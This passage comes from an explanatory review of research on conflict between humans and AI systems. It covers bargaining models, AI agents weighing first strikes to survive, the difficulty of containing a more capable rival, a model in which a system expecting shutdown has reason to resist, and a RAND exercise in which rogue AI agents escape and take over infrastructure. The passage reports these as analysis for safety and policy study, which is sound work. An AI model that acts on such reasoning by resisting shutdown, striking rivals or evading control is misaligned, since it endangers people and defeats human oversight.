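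Goldstein's remedies include better tests of abilities that matter in war, a cap on improvements in AI, trade between humans and AI, and a place for AI in democratic institutions. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over its borders. Property and territory would give AI systems something to lose, but also resources they could use to fight. Goldstein does not give a probability of war, and a model with only two sides leaves out alliances between particular states and AI systems.

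### Disclosure and commitment between AI agents

AI agents might be better than humans at avoiding war with each other. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an analysis from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two methods they could use. If they doubted each other's strength or intentions, each could give the other a copy of itself to inspect. To make a treaty binding, they could jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry it out. Human governments can do neither, so these methods would help less in a conflict between humans and AI. Humans might inspect an AI system, but they could not let it inspect their own minds to confirm that they would keep a promise.

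Sometimes agents will reveal their true strength simply because they can prove it. Suppose their strengths range from 1 to 10. The strongest will prove its strength, because otherwise rivals would take it for average. The agent at 9 is then the strongest of those that haven't, so it has the same reason to do so, and so on down the scale. This reasoning fails if proving one's strength also reveals a secret weapon or a weakness. The inspecting copies could avoid this problem by reporting only what the two sides need for a bargain.

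Clifton sees several ways this could fail. Early AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. An agent that spent time making itself transparent might fall behind a rival that did not. Some agents may also be so complex that others could learn what they would fight for only by running resource-intensive simulations of them.

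A better ability to make commitments could even cause conflict. If one agent irrevocably demands 70 per cent of a resource before learning that another has irrevocably demanded 50 per cent, they will fight even if both regret it. A partial improvement in credibility may also encourage agents to make more threats. Clifton suggests that agents could agree in advance on a further bargaining procedure to use if their demands clash.

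*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) presents a later model from the same organisation, in which agents can make commitments that depend on each other's. For example, an agent might demand everything if it could prove that its rival would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. It might also avoid learning about the rival's commitments, so that the rival could gain nothing by committing first, but the rival could do the same. DiGiovanni does not assume that agents correctly predict each other's commitments, so high intelligence alone does not guarantee peace in this model.

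Clifton warns that training an AI agent to beat its opponents, rather than to do well, could produce something like spite. A spiteful agent counts the damage a conflict does to its opponent as a gain, so there are fewer bargains it prefers to fighting.

AI agents on an open network may also not know who else is there. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies whether an agent that wants to survive should strike a rival it has found when unseen agents might help the agent, attack it or strike the rival themselves. In one example, the rival is certain to keep attacking. If no unseen agent acts, the agent survives an average of 2.63 periods over a short horizon if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

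Striking is the better choice regardless of the agent's other beliefs only if it puts the chance that an unseen agent acts at 44.5 per cent or less. Over 200 later periods, this limit falls to 3.9 per cent. Above these limits, striking may still be right, but the agent needs some reason to think that the others will not punish it. To justify a first strike, an agent therefore has to consider these other agents as well as its rival.

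### Why a more capable rival is hard to stop

Goldstein's analysis does not apply to AI far stronger than humans, because such an AI would lose so little by fighting that it would not need to bargain. When the gap is smaller, the weaker side still has to work out what its rival might do.

In *Vingean uncertainty*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses chess to explain the difficulty. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as it does by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict every move, but can still predict that Deep Blue will win. The idea is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about a mind greater than his own.

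Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each a 5 per cent chance. A machine that picked moves at random with those same chances would be equally hard to predict on each turn, but the observer would expect it to lose. A strange move by the random machine is probably a blunder, whereas one by Deep Blue probably means that the observer has missed something.

A weaker side may not be able to tell how far behind it is. *Belief in Intelligence* points out that a poor chess player would predict the same moves for world champion Garry Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, because in both cases the poor player can only guess the best move.

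A defender that can't list its rival's options can't block them one by one. If the rival has ten ways to reach its goal and the defender thinks of eight, perfect protection against those eight still leaves two. The defender might not recognise those two even if it saw them. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing a drawing of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century. People then could understand cooling a house with river water, but they didn't know the physics needed to see that the machine would work.

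A rival that plans better than the coercer is also harder to coerce. To use denial, the coercer must know what the rival's plan depends on, and the rival may find a substitute that the coercer has not considered. To use punishment, the coercer must know what the rival values. It may have a good idea of this, since predicting a rival's goal does not require predicting its moves, but it may not know which losses the rival can easily make up.

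Superior intelligence helps less when the possibilities are few and known. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Likewise, if a defender hides a project at random among identical sites, even a brilliant attacker can only guess which site holds it. Real situations are rarely this limited, and a cleverer attacker might find a way to harm the project without striking any of the sites.

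### What the weaker side still has

No planner, however intelligent, can predict everything. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* bases this claim on chaos theory, which studies systems where small uncertainties grow exponentially. Detailed weather simulations become useless after about ten days. AI Impacts calculates that in pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks the ball hits. At that rate, measuring the ball's position a hundred times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about three bounces.

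Such limits rule out a perfect long-range plan, but a rival may not need one, just as a pinball player can keep the ball in play by reacting to it. The limits also apply to the weaker side, and a rival that notices changes sooner and responds better can still win. The limits help the defender mainly because the rival must sometimes act without being sure of success, which makes the fear of retaliation more likely to deter it.

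Material resources are a firmer advantage. An AI system needs chips and electricity, and at first humans would control most of them. Under Lanchester's square law, a force outnumbered ten to one needs units a hundred times as effective to match its opponent. The law is only a rough guide, but it shows how far numbers could offset better planning. Humans would lose this advantage if an AI system acquired enough computers to run many copies of itself, or if some people chose to work with it.

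The weaker side may also be able to act first. Humans could move against a system while it was still confined to a few data centres and could do little to respond. But they would have to recognise the danger before the system had done much to reveal it. If they shut down every system that might become dangerous, they would lose much of the benefit of AI. And by the logic of Saklakov's model, a system that expected to be shut down whatever it did would have a stronger reason to resist.

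Some of the most promising preparations are defensive. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes an optimistic RAND paper on protecting critical infrastructure against a future superintelligence. If such protection worked, it would also help against a hostile state or a company that used AI to seize power. Defenders would not need to know the attacker's goals, though they would still have to protect against methods they had not thought of.

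### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

In a companion to the exercises described earlier, Predd and colleagues tested how the US government might respond to AI agents that nobody controlled. They ran the "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all, and published the results that October. Participants played senior national security officials advising the president. Seven held or had held such posts, but three of the four groups consisted mainly of analysts.

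The two-hour exercise began with a cyberattack that took over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, investigators traced the attack to AI agents that had spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take control of factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

If participants thought China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise in case China also moved against Taiwan. If they thought it was rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They saw these responses as incompatible, so a mistake about the attacker could have led the United States to confront the country whose help it most needed.

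The government also lacked practical ways to act. Participants in all four runs wanted to shut down the affected machines, but they did not know which were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. The government would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and operated the machines. Predd and colleagues report that many participants thought an effective response might be "nearly impossible" once the agents had spread as widely as the scenario described.

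That judgement depends on a scenario in which the agents had already escaped and spread, so it does not show how likely this is or whether earlier action could have stopped them. Four discussions also cannot show how a real government would perform, though they are better evidence of what experienced people would find missing in such a crisis.

Participants had no way to coerce the attacker. The agents did not communicate, and participants said they needed to understand the agents' motives before they could try to talk to them. Without that knowledge, officials could not tell which threats would matter to the agents or which promises the agents would believe, so they were left with brute force and defence.

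Participants identified some steps worth taking whoever was responsible for the attack: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted backup systems, a response plan and the ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly. Private AI companies have much of the expertise for that analysis, so the government would have to arrange access to it before a crisis.
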